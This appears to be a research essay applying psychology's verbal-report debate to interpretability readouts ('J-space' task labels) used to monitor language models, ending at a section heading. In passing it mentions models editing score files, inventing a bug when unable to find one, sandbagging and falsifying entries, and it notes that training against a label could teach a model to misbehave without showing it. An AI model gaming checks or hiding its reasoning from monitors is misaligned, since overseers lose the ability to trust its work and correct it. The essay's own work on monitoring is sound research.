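Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory on four tasks. Each of 24 students did the tasks under different conditions, so on any given task some thought aloud while others worked in silence. In the gambles task, students picked the bet with the higher expected payoff, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. In the matrices task, a picture puzzle, they found the figure missing from a pattern.

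| Task | Risk to accuracy, on Russo and colleagues' reading of the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points | 22% longer |
| Anagrams | None | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Some, from the load on memory | Down 14 percentage points | 7% longer, not reliable |
| Picture matrices | Some, from turning images into words | No reliable change | 7% longer, not reliable |

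The drop in addition fits a warning in Ericsson and Simon's book that speaking could disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory. The matrices are also less of a problem for Ericsson and Simon than Russo and colleagues suggest, because in 1980 they had predicted that putting images into words would mainly slow people down. The gambles result is harder to explain. Russo and colleagues speculate that students did the multiplication properly, instead of taking shortcuts, because they knew someone would hear their mistakes. If so, having an audience changed their thinking, rather than speaking itself.

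Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so a few who were unusually good at mental multiplication could have produced some of the gain. All the students had practised several kinds of report beforehand, including one that asked them to explain where they had looked and why, and Russo and colleagues couldn't rule out that this habit of explaining carried over. Even so, they reasonably recommended that researchers compare people who think aloud with a silent group, because the theory can't yet guarantee that speaking makes no difference. They wanted to keep the think-aloud method, which they thought gave better insight into thinking than any other.

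The experiment also supports the preference for reports made during a task. When students solved a matrix in silence and then described their thinking with only their answer in front of them, they made 4.6 statements on average, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud. On addition problems, students who could look at the problem again when reporting afterwards made more statements (13.3) than students who thought aloud (10.1). Some of these extra statements were probably reconstructions, since anyone looking at a sum can work out what the steps must have been.

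*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which was indistinguishable from zero. Describing or explaining one's thoughts did change performance, usually for the better, and every kind of report tended to make tasks take longer. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern three decades earlier. According to *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013), 47 of the 94 studies, with 1,995 participants, tested thinking aloud alone, while 27, with 875 participants, asked for explanations.

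Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Russo and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy when they averaged over their four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. Fox and colleagues checked whether visual tasks differed from others and still found no effect of thinking aloud. But Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues in which people who thought aloud solved fewer spatial problems than a silent group, but about as many verbal ones. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's own study, 32 people tried to crack a four-digit code while other small tasks interrupted them. Those who thought aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions, and the effect on how many codes they solved depended on the type of interruption.

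Problems that people solve through sudden insight may be another exception. According to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, a review of research on how people monitor their own reasoning, speaking can draw attention to obvious features that are easy to describe but don't help, so that weaker ideas that would lead to the solution never become conscious. Not every study finds this effect, and the review notes that differences in method may explain why.

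Even a perfect null result would show only that speaking doesn't affect performance. People could perform equally well with or without speaking and still describe their thinking wrongly. Russo and colleagues call an effect on performance "reactivity" and an inaccurate report "nonveridicality", and say that nonveridicality is nearly impossible to test without another source of information about the process. Eye movements provide a little of that information. Researchers studying a language model have an advantage because they can record its internal states without making it do anything extra, then alter those states to see whether its behaviour changes.

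### Hurlburt's objection to both camps

Hurlburt thought both sides had overlooked the best kind of report. His participants went about their day until a beep sounded, then described what they had been experiencing at that moment. He trained them to do this and did not ask why they had the experience or whether it was typical. He considered his method exempt from Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion because the beep interrupts thinking as it happens.

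Hurlburt also rejected Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud is the closest reflection of thought. His participants often reported several things happening at once, such as an image alongside inner speech. Some described sensing the rhythm of a sentence without its words. They could take half an hour to describe a single second, and he concluded that a person talking in real time must leave most of this out. He called thinking aloud a "one-dimensional representation" of something with many dimensions. He also preferred his own method to Ericsson and Simon's other favoured method, asking for a report straight after a task, because the task might have lasted several minutes.

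Hurlburt's criticism weakens the claim that such reports are complete more than the claim that they are accurate. Ericsson and Simon already accept that people leave things out, and a supervisor who wants to know which task someone is doing may not need to know the rhythm of their inner speech. Hurlburt's evidence also consists of self-reports, and thirty minutes gives people plenty of time to add details that weren't there. He concedes that avoiding the earlier objections doesn't make his method accurate. But his point about simultaneous thoughts matters for monitoring, since a person may be doing the assigned task while thinking about something else, and putting either into words could hide the other.

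### What the view predicts for a task label

Reading a label with the J-lens is most like Level 1, because the model doesn't have to describe or justify anything. Asking the model afterwards why it did something is more like the questions that misled Nisbett and Wilson's participants. An activation verbalizer is in between, because it reads the state from the moment in question but could fill gaps in its description with plausible guesses.

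If the conditional view applies to models, labels should be informative when a task requires deliberate steps. This prediction differs from the sceptical one when the model departs from its instructions. A sceptic would expect the model that edits the score file to have the label "optimising". On Ericsson and Simon's account, the model would have to keep track of the file, the score and the change it plans to make, so words for these should appear in the label.

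If the conditional view is right, well-practised behaviour may have no label at all. A model practises through training, so a habit that training has reinforced many times, such as adding chocolate to recipes, might operate without any word for it in the readout. Researchers could test this by reading the same label at several points during training. If the label faded while the behaviour continued, the result would resemble what Dean and Martin saw with their syllables. People speed up as they automate a step, but a model sends each token through the same stack of layers however familiar the task is, so researchers would have to rely on the readout and on interventions to detect the change.

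On this view, "falsifying" in the readout would be a reason to investigate, but the absence of such words wouldn't prove that nothing was wrong. The prediction also depends on an analogy that might fail. Ericsson and Simon's argument works for people because short-term memory supplies both the next step of a task and the words a person says about it. Labels would be as trustworthy only if a language model also used a common store for both.

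## The workspace view: the label is part of what produces the behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model has such a common store. They think some parts of the model write concepts into the J-space, and many other parts read them there, both to work out answers and to report on them. If so, the model is using the words that appear in the readout, and changing one should change what the model does. That would not happen if the word only described a process running elsewhere.

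The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In his theory, the brain consists of specialised processors that mostly work in parallel and in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues use the theory for its predictions about function, for example that one item in the workspace should serve many different operations. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

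Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a practical reason why a model might develop something like this. His argument appears in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic requested. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which fact will be needed later. Many later circuits might need "basketball", so it is efficient for all of them to read it in the same form. Nanda adds that a concept might not take this shared form if only one circuit writes it and only one reads it. A specialised habit could therefore depend on concepts that the J-lens never shows.

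### How a swap works

To test whether a word is in use, researchers exchange it for another inside the model and see what happens. Suppose they want to replace "spider" with "ant" in an internal state h. They put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The result is a pair of numbers for how much "spider" and how much "ant" the state contains. The researchers exchange the two numbers, which gives σ(c), and write them back:

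h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, let "spider" be (1, 0, 0), "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state h be (4.6, 0.8, 5). The state contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", because 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.6, 0.8, 0). After the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant", so the new state is (3.4, 3.2, 5). The 5 stays the same because both word vectors are 0 in the third coordinate. The pseudoinverse is needed because the word vectors overlap. A dot product with "ant" would give 3.4 units for the original state, but 2.4 of those come from "spider".

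In most of the experiments, the researchers made the swap at every token position across a band of middle layers, then let the model finish its computation.

### Swaps on reports and on reasoning

In the simplest experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When the direction for "Soccer" was swapped with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is weak evidence by itself, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words.

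In a second, more informative version, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, by recording the model's state when someone asked it to talk about that concept. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

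Having a word in the J-space also doesn't force the model to say it. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the question. The model didn't mention lightning until the point in its reply where it reported the thought.

The experiments on reasoning are more important for monitoring, because the swapped word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. In another experiment, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and had already chosen "fight" as the rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was already using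 the planned word to choose the words before it.

On 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that they don't work by inserting the new answer directly. If the vector for "ant" worked because it already contained some "6", swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6".

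The researchers then repeated the splitting test on 90 such questions. For each intermediate concept, they built a probe by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and separated the J-space part from the rest.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens word vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
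| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the workspace view. The rest of the probe holds 85 to 90% of the variance and has a moderate effect, but later layers can use it to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the concept's J-space content at its original values, most of the effect disappeared. On these questions, the model seems largely unable to use the intermediate concept without passing it through the J-space.

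In about four out of ten trials, the swap did not produce the matching answer, and these failures are harder to interpret. The word vector may be only a rough copy of the concept the model was using, in which case a better lens would fix the problem. Or the model may have reached its answer by a route that didn't depend on the word, in which case a monitor reading the word would be misled about what produced the answer.

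### "Repeat" and "switch"

"Spider" and "fight" describe what a task is about, but a monitor needs to know what the model is doing. The closest test of this used a small decision task. The researchers showed the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A. In one prompt they told it that the latest outcome had made it happy, and in the other that it had made it sad. Both prompts told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its previous choice and asked for a single letter. The researchers read the model's state at the full stop that ended the prompt, then replaced the directions for the strategy they found there with those from the other prompt.

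| Latest outcome | Words in the readout | Choice | Choice after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | "repeat", "continuation" | A | B |
| Sad | "switch", "change" | B | A |

The model has to work out a strategy from the outcome, then apply it to its last choice to get a letter. The exchange happens between these steps, and the second step uses the new word.

This is closer to a task label than anything in the two-hop questions. "Repeat" names an operation and never appears in the output. It also can't simply be echoing the prompt, as "counting" might have been, because both prompts mention both strategies and only the appropriate one appears strongly in the readout. Nanda calls the result "particularly compelling". He sees no reason for the model to represent a choice of strategy at a full stop unless it is going to use that choice, and he has no good alternative explanation.

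In the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the last choice was A, so repeating always meant choosing A. Swapping the directions would therefore cause the same flip if they represented the letters themselves. This seems unlikely, because the word directions come from ordinary text, where "repeat" has no special link to A. Running the task with a history ending in B would settle the question, since "repeat" should then produce B. The researchers also present this result as an example, without the success rate over many versions that they give for the two-hop questions.

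A larger limitation is that "repeat" is only a decision within a task. The prompt has already set the task, which is to pick a letter according to how the last choice turned out. The exchange changes which option the model takes, but not the task. The result therefore doesn't show that a word such as "translating" controls whether the model translates.

Some kinds of monitoring, though, may need to detect only a decision within a task. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, it chose to insert an invented one instead of continuing to look. This choice has the same form as the one between "repeat" and "switch". If such choices generally pass through the J-space, a monitor could catch a substituted task when the model turns to it, even if no word controls the task as a whole.

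### One word, many operations

A workspace should let many processes use the same item. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for different facts about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. For every question, they made the same swap inside the model, replacing "France" with "China", and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. None of these operations relied on a separate copy of "France" that the swap missed.

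The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in total. The model gave the answer for the new item in 76 of them (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on number words. Months were in between, and swaps on animals rarely worked. In most of the failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original item. *J-Space* sensibly presents these figures as evidence that different operations reuse the concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer.

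The more strongly a word was present before the swap, the more likely the swap was to work. Countries were strongly present and numbers only weakly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its concept of "three" may not match the vector for the token "three". Either way, a monitor could treat a strong label as more likely to be in use than a weak one, although researchers would first have to show that the pattern holds for words that name activities.

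The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that spread J-space content. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, so the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The model then reported an implanted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off the same number of random heads caused no drop. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads seem to matter a lot for making a concept available later, but little for ordinary text prediction.

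### What the model loses without the J-space

Swaps test one word at a time. To see what the J-space does overall, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token position across a band of layers. They left in the directions for the model's ten most likely output words, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers two-hop questions almost perfectly, but the heavy version reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

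They then tried 14 tasks. Two used the same set of school mathematics problems, one with written working and one without. The other twelve fell into two groups.

| Little or no effect, even under heavy ablation | Performance falls well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a passage |
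| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Writing sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Two-hop questions |

Tasks in the left-hand column mostly require the model to recognise or select something, while those in the right-hand column require it to produce something that depends on what it has worked out. The researchers admit that they can't predict which column a new task will belong in. This limits what someone monitoring the model could conclude from a label. A model can apparently answer a multiple-choice test without its strongest J-space content, so a label that appears during such a test may have little to do with how the model picks its answers.

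On the mathematics problems, ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to store intermediate results in the text. To answer directly, it must hold each result internally until the next step. If it writes down "21", it can read the number back later, so removing it from the model's internal state matters less. Monitoring the J-space would therefore complement reading the model's written reasoning, since the model would rely on the J-space most when a supervisor has no written steps to read.

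However, the ablation doesn't isolate task labels, because it removes the ten strongest words, whatever they are. When the model fails to translate afterwards, it may have lost the label "translating" or the meaning of the sentence, and we can't tell which from the scores.

In a more selective ablation, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country or a country that the sentence was not describing. With "France" removed from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked for the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model seems to need the word in those layers to avoid saying it. Similarly, the model could be using a word like "blackmail" to avoid blackmail,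 so a monitor can't assume that a word that affects the model's behaviour names what the model is about to do.

### What the commentators accept

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains invited responses to the research, published by Anthropic. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, turned Baars's idea into a theory of how the brain works. They accept that J-space content is globally available, meaning the model can select it and use it flexibly. They describe swapping the contents of a workspace as an experiment neuroscientists can only dream of.

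Dehaene and Naccache mainly doubt how closely the model resembles the brain. A transformer has no loops that keep activity going within a single pass through its layers. They also thought the first draft hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers responded with a new experiment that fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the model's state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge this sharp transition but are still unsure how closely the system's limits match those of the human workspace. If labels for activities settle in the same way, a readout could show one clear label even when the input was ambiguous.

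They also raise a doubt closer to the sceptical view of human reports. Earlier work by the same Anthropic group found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to choice blindness and suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, although they say the evidence is still thin.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The next is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, with specialised modules that all receive its contents. They think the evidence for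 the first claim is strong. They see signs of the second but aren't convinced. On the third, they note that the research doesn't show separate modules of the kind the theory describes.

The difference between the first two claims matters for monitoring. Butlin and his co-authors imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and each kind works through its own mechanisms. The J-lens would find both, because it detects anything that affects future words. In such a model, success with "spider" and "France" would be little evidence about "falsifying". If there is a single stream with shared mechanisms, there is more reason to expect words for activities to behave like words for animals and countries. The attention heads that spread J-space content are evidence of a shared mechanism, but the researchers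 chose them by their average scores, and Butlin and his co-authors point out that each head might serve only a fragment of the J-space.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He offers no opinion on whether this memory is a global workspace. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour but less useful for confirming them, because he expects many false positives.

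### Replication on an open model

Working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also tried to repeat the experiments on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps on reports had a weak but positive effect. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

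The two-hop result fits the workspace view less well. Swapping the intermediate worked to some extent on Qwen, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. In Claude, swapping the intermediate had its effect first, as we would expect if the model worked out the country and then the capital. Nanda describes how a model could reach "Paris" without taking these steps in order. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might derive a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and a request for a capital from the rest of the sentence, then add the two. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because "France" and "Paris" share that Frenchness, but "France" would not be a step in the computation. He thinks the timing in Claude rules out this explanation for Claude, and that his own questions were too easy to show the same pattern in Qwen. So far, the evidence that swaps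 act on real intermediate steps comes mainly from Claude.

The test on Gemma 3 in *J-Space* doesn't help with this, because it involved reading the word lists without making any swaps. Other researchers could easily try swaps, since Anthropic has released its code and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models.

### Whether any word governs a whole task

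Nanda and his colleagues also found some evidence about labels for procedures in Qwen. Its vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思, "what does it mean". This token and three similar ones appeared in the readout when the model read ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. When extra text made the meaning clear, the tokens mostly disappeared. They seem to label the model's attempt to work out how to interpret a sentence.

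To test whether the tokens had any effect, the researchers pushed the model's state away from them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. With the tokens suppressed, it listed the health benefits of eggs. The intervention also made it less likely to continue a poem in rhyme or answer a note marked "wordplay" with wordplay.

These results are preliminary. They cover two prompts in each of three categories, and the researchers chose prompts where the tokens were especially prominent. Simply removing the tokens had little effect. The behaviour changed when the researchers subtracted them as strongly as they could while keeping the model coherent, which may have damaged its handling of ambiguity in some other way. The tokens also appeared on gibberish, so they may indicate confusion rather than an attempt to resolve it.

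Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model stores from finding the algorithm that computes with them. The J-lens mainly finds variables. "Spider" is a variable, and so is "repeat" if the model treats it as a setting with two possible values. A label for the whole task would also have to determine which operations the model carries out. Earlier research gives some reason to think this is possible. Interpretability researchers have found "function vectors", directions that make a model perform a simple operation such as giving the opposite of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues note that some of these also decode to meaningful words.

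Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to translate a paragraph, replacing "translating" with "summarising" in its J-space, and seeing which task it does. If it produced a summary, the label would be controlling the task. But it might well keep translating. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. When they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named a French author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

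## What a label must pass to count as a valid report

The swap from "Spanish" to "French" affected Claude's choice of author but apparently not the language it wrote in, so we must say which process a label is supposed to report before calling it valid. Psychologists who study unconscious learning have a similar problem. People often improve at a task without being able to say what they learned, and the psychologists must work out whether those people are unaware of it or were asked the wrong questions. Their standards and those from the dispute over verbal reports suggest six tests for a task label.

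### Asking about the right information

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed the evidence that people can learn something without being aware of it. They concluded that nobody had satisfactorily shown this, largely because the tests of awareness were too weak, and set two requirements for a better test.

Their Information Criterion requires a test to target the information that changed people's performance. Suppose an experimenter designs a task that people can do better by learning a rule, I. They improve but can't report I. They may have learned something simpler, I*, that also helps. If the experimenter accepts only I as a correct answer, even a perfect report of I* will count as ignorance.

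The Sensitivity Criterion requires an awareness test to pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge. This is very hard to prove, so Shanks and St. John suggest a more practical standard, in which the awareness test gives people the same cues as the task and changes only the instructions.

They apply both criteria to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. Participants pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Trials came in sets of seven, and the target's locations on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its location on trial 7. Over 4,608 sets, participants got faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. No participant could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

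This apparently unconscious knowledge may have been conscious, because participants got credit only if they named four locations and the one that followed. The target's location on the sixth trial was informative by itself, since after appearing in one particular quarter, the target was twice as likely to appear next in some quarters as in others. Someone who had noticed this could have responded faster, described the pattern correctly and still been counted as unaware.

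A researcher looking for the label "sandbagging" could make the same mistake. If a model underperforms by following a narrower plan, such as choosing the second-best answer, the readout might contain words for that plan instead, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the label had missed the process.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) extends these criteria to four. Reliability means that factors with no effect on the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the report either. Relevance is the paper's name for the Information Criterion. Immediacy means collecting the report during the behaviour, if doing so doesn't alter the behaviour, or as soon as possible afterwards. Sensitivity again means giving people the best conditions for remembering. In a commentary on the article, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that studies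 of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of what people know about their own thinking.

Newell and Shanks also distinguish the immediate cause of a decision from earlier causes. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, which she learned from her mother. Even if she has forgotten where she learned this, she can correctly report why she ordered the spinach. Newell and Shanks use this distinction to defend the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, much as *Telling Just What We Know* does.

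This defence helps a supervisor less. A model that adds chocolate to a recipe might have the label "improving flavour", which could accurately describe its immediate decision, but the supervisor wants to know about the earlier cause, a bias from training. A label's relevance therefore depends on what the monitor has to find.

### The silent dog method

A report can match behaviour yet be unrelated to its cause. The words might produce the behaviour, the behaviour might produce the words, or something else might produce both. In 1986 the psychologist Steven Hayes proposed three experimental controls to separate these possibilities. He called them the "silent dog" method, after a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog's failure to bark helps identify the culprit. Cabello and O'Hora (2002) explain the purpose of each control in *Addressing the Limitations of Protocol Analysis in the Study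 of Complex Human Behavior*.

| Control | Result required | Explanation it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Some people think aloud and others work in silence | Both groups perform alike | Speaking changed how people did the task |
| A second activity, such as reciting the alphabet, disrupts people's self-talk | Performance changes | The self-talk was irrelevant |
| New participants receive the transcripts before they start | Their performance changes consistently, in line with what the transcripts contain | The content of the self-talk was irrelevant |

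If all three results are as required, the method's supporters conclude that people were at least partly following instructions they gave themselves, and that those who worked in silence were using equivalent ones. If any result fails, the transcripts don't support a conclusion either way. Hayes, White and Bissett (1998) argue in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method* that this avoids many of the usual worries about whether reports are complete or accurate. Cabello Luque and O'Hora (2016) explain in *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* that the aim is to show that the spoken words have the same function as the private ones, even if the words differ. This is a sensible aim for task labels too, since a model's internal state is not a sentence that a lens could copy.

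In *Human Schedule Performance, Protocol Analysis, and the "Silent Dog" Methodology* (2004), Cabello, Luciano and colleagues tried the first two controls on 12 students. The students moved a circle around a grid by pressing the space bar and then an arrow key. Sometimes they had to press the space bar exactly eight times, and sometimes once after waiting at least three seconds. The screen didn't show which rule applied.

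Students who thought aloud did about as well as those who worked in silence. Extra tasks, such as counting backwards or adding numbers, hurt performance while they lasted, although the effect had faded by the end of the experiment. One student who had mastered both rules got no trials right during these interruptions. Among the six who thought aloud, performance had a correlation of 0.76 with counting and −0.87 with describing the task. Counting tended to start before performance improved, which suggests it helped. The researchers didn't run the third control, and relied on earlier studies in which people who were encouraged to count did better.

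With three students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of speaking. The other controls have weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Adding numbers takes attention as well as disrupting self-talk, so it might hurt performance on a task that involves no self-talk. And a transcript can help a newcomer even if its author never relied on the words, just as a recipe from a cook who works by habit can help a beginner. Cabello Luque and O'Hora list only six studies that explicitly used the method. Four of them included all three controls, and the procedures varied a lot.

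### The six tests

To apply these ideas to a model, researchers need independent evidence of which process is running. They also have to decide in advance what counts as the label appearing. For example, they might require one of a fixed list of words to rank in the top ten at some middle layer.

| Test | Requirement | Measurement on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The label appears whenever the process runs | Share of episodes with the process in which the label appears |
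| Specificity | The label is absent when the process does not run | Share of episodes without the process in which the label is absent |
| Timing | The label appears before or during the act, not only after it | Number of tokens from the label's first appearance to the start and end of the act |
| Added information | The label tells an observer more than the visible text does | Gain in an observer's accuracy on new episodes from seeing the label as well as the text |
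| Causal dependence | Changing the label changes the behaviour | Effect of a swap or ablation, compared with an equally large change in an unrelated direction |
| Non-reactivity | Reading the label, or acting on it, does not change what it tracks | Change in the behaviour, and in the other five results, after monitoring begins |

Coverage and specificity come from a distinction that Russo and colleagues draw between errors of omission, such as leaving out a thought, and errors of commission, such as reporting a thought that never occurred. They regard invented thoughts as usually more serious, because a psychologist will analyse them as if they were real. For a supervisor, omissions may be more serious, because a missed act of sabotage could do far more harm than an unnecessary review.

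The Sensitivity Criterion also requires coverage, so researchers should try more than one way of reading a state before deciding that it contains no label. They should test familiar tasks as well as new ones, because Cabello and colleagues noticed that their students' reports became shorter and less frequent over time. To test specificity, they could put the word "count" in a prompt that asks for a translation. If the label is still "counting", it reflects the prompt's wording rather than the model's process. Newell and Shanks would call this a failure of reliability.

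Timing corresponds to immediacy. Psychologists must choose between interrupting people and relying on their memory. Austin and Delaney (1998), in *Protocol Analysis as a Tool for Behavior Analysis*, suggest collecting reports afterwards when a task is very quick. But people can then work out an answer from their own behaviour. Shanks and St. John give the example of someone who has learned to expect a shock after a tone, notices their body reacting to the tone and infers that the tone predicts a shock. A model can likewise read what it has already written. If "falsifying" first appears after the model has entered a false number, the label may only show that the model recognises the number as false. The label could still help a later investigation, but it would come too late to block the entry.

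To test whether a label adds information, researchers can compare it with an outside observer's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people's reports about themselves. Newell and Shanks think later studies have shown that people can do better than outsiders, but the comparison is still a good standard for labels. Suppose a model does what its prompt suggests in 950 of 1,000 episodes, and its label always names the task in the prompt. The label is right 95% of the time, but someone who has read the prompt learns nothing new from it. Researchers therefore need plenty of episodes in which the model departs from its prompt. They also need a capable observer, because a careless one would make the label look more useful than it is.

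Ablating or swapping the label tests whether the model's behaviour causally depends on it. Ablation is like disrupting someone's self-talk, while a swap is closer to giving a new participant someone else's transcript. After a swap, the behaviour should shift towards the task the new label names. If replacing "translating" with "summarising" makes the model stop translating and produce gibberish, the swap may just have damaged the model.

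A label could fail this test of causal dependence and still be useful if the process driving the behaviour reliably produced it as a by-product. Smoke detectors work in the same way, because fires reliably produce smoke even though smoke doesn't cause fires. But further training could break this link without changing the behaviour. Training is less likely to remove a label that the behaviour depends on, so causal dependence is a reason to expect the label to keep working in new conditions.

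The non-reactivity requirement comes from Russo and colleagues and from the first silent dog control. Shanks and St. John describe a study by Baeyens and colleagues that failed to meet it. Participants seemed to be aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when tested after learning, but 77% when they also had to rate their awareness during learning, because the questions drew their attention to the relationships. The evidence that talking aloud affects performance is more mixed. *Verbal Mediation During Auditory Equivalence Class Formation Using Go/No-Go Successive Matching-to-Sample* (2024) suggests that it may sometimes interfere with learning relations between sounds, but the study had only eight participants, and several other studies found no harm.

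Reading a model's state should not change its output, but acting on the label is riskier. If developers penalise a model whenever the label "falsifying" appears, the model might learn to falsify without producing that label. Researchers would have to repeat the other five tests after any such training.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Russo and colleagues point out that psychologists have no perfect record of a person's thinking to check reports against. Researchers have every number in a model's computation, but they usually can't tell from those numbers which task the model is doing. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in a particular way, partly solve this problem. If researchers train a model to underperform on certain questions, they know what it learned to do and when it should do it. They may not know how it does it, though, so the Information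 Criterion still applies.

Researchers can swap one word in a model and rerun it from exactly the same state, but they can't interrupt a person's self-talk as selectively or return the person to the same state for a second attempt. Causal dependence is therefore the test where research on models can most improve on psychology.

The comparison is weakest on what a label means. A participant who says "I was counting" is making a claim to an experimenter who asked for the truth, whereas the word "counting" in a readout isn't a claim and may not even refer to what the model is doing. When a label is "wrong", the mistake is in what someone inferred from it. Because nobody asked the model anything, a wrong label isn't a lie, but researchers also can't assume that the label is an attempt at a truthful account. An activation verbalizer writes sentences that look like claims, but nothing in its training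 requires them to be true.

A lens also ranks the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas a person mentions only a few things. For a 500-token answer, the top ten words at each of 20 layers add up to 100,000 entries. Anyone who searches these after learning that the model misbehaved will probably find a word that seems to fit, so the word list and threshold have to be fixed before the search.

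### How many alarms would be right

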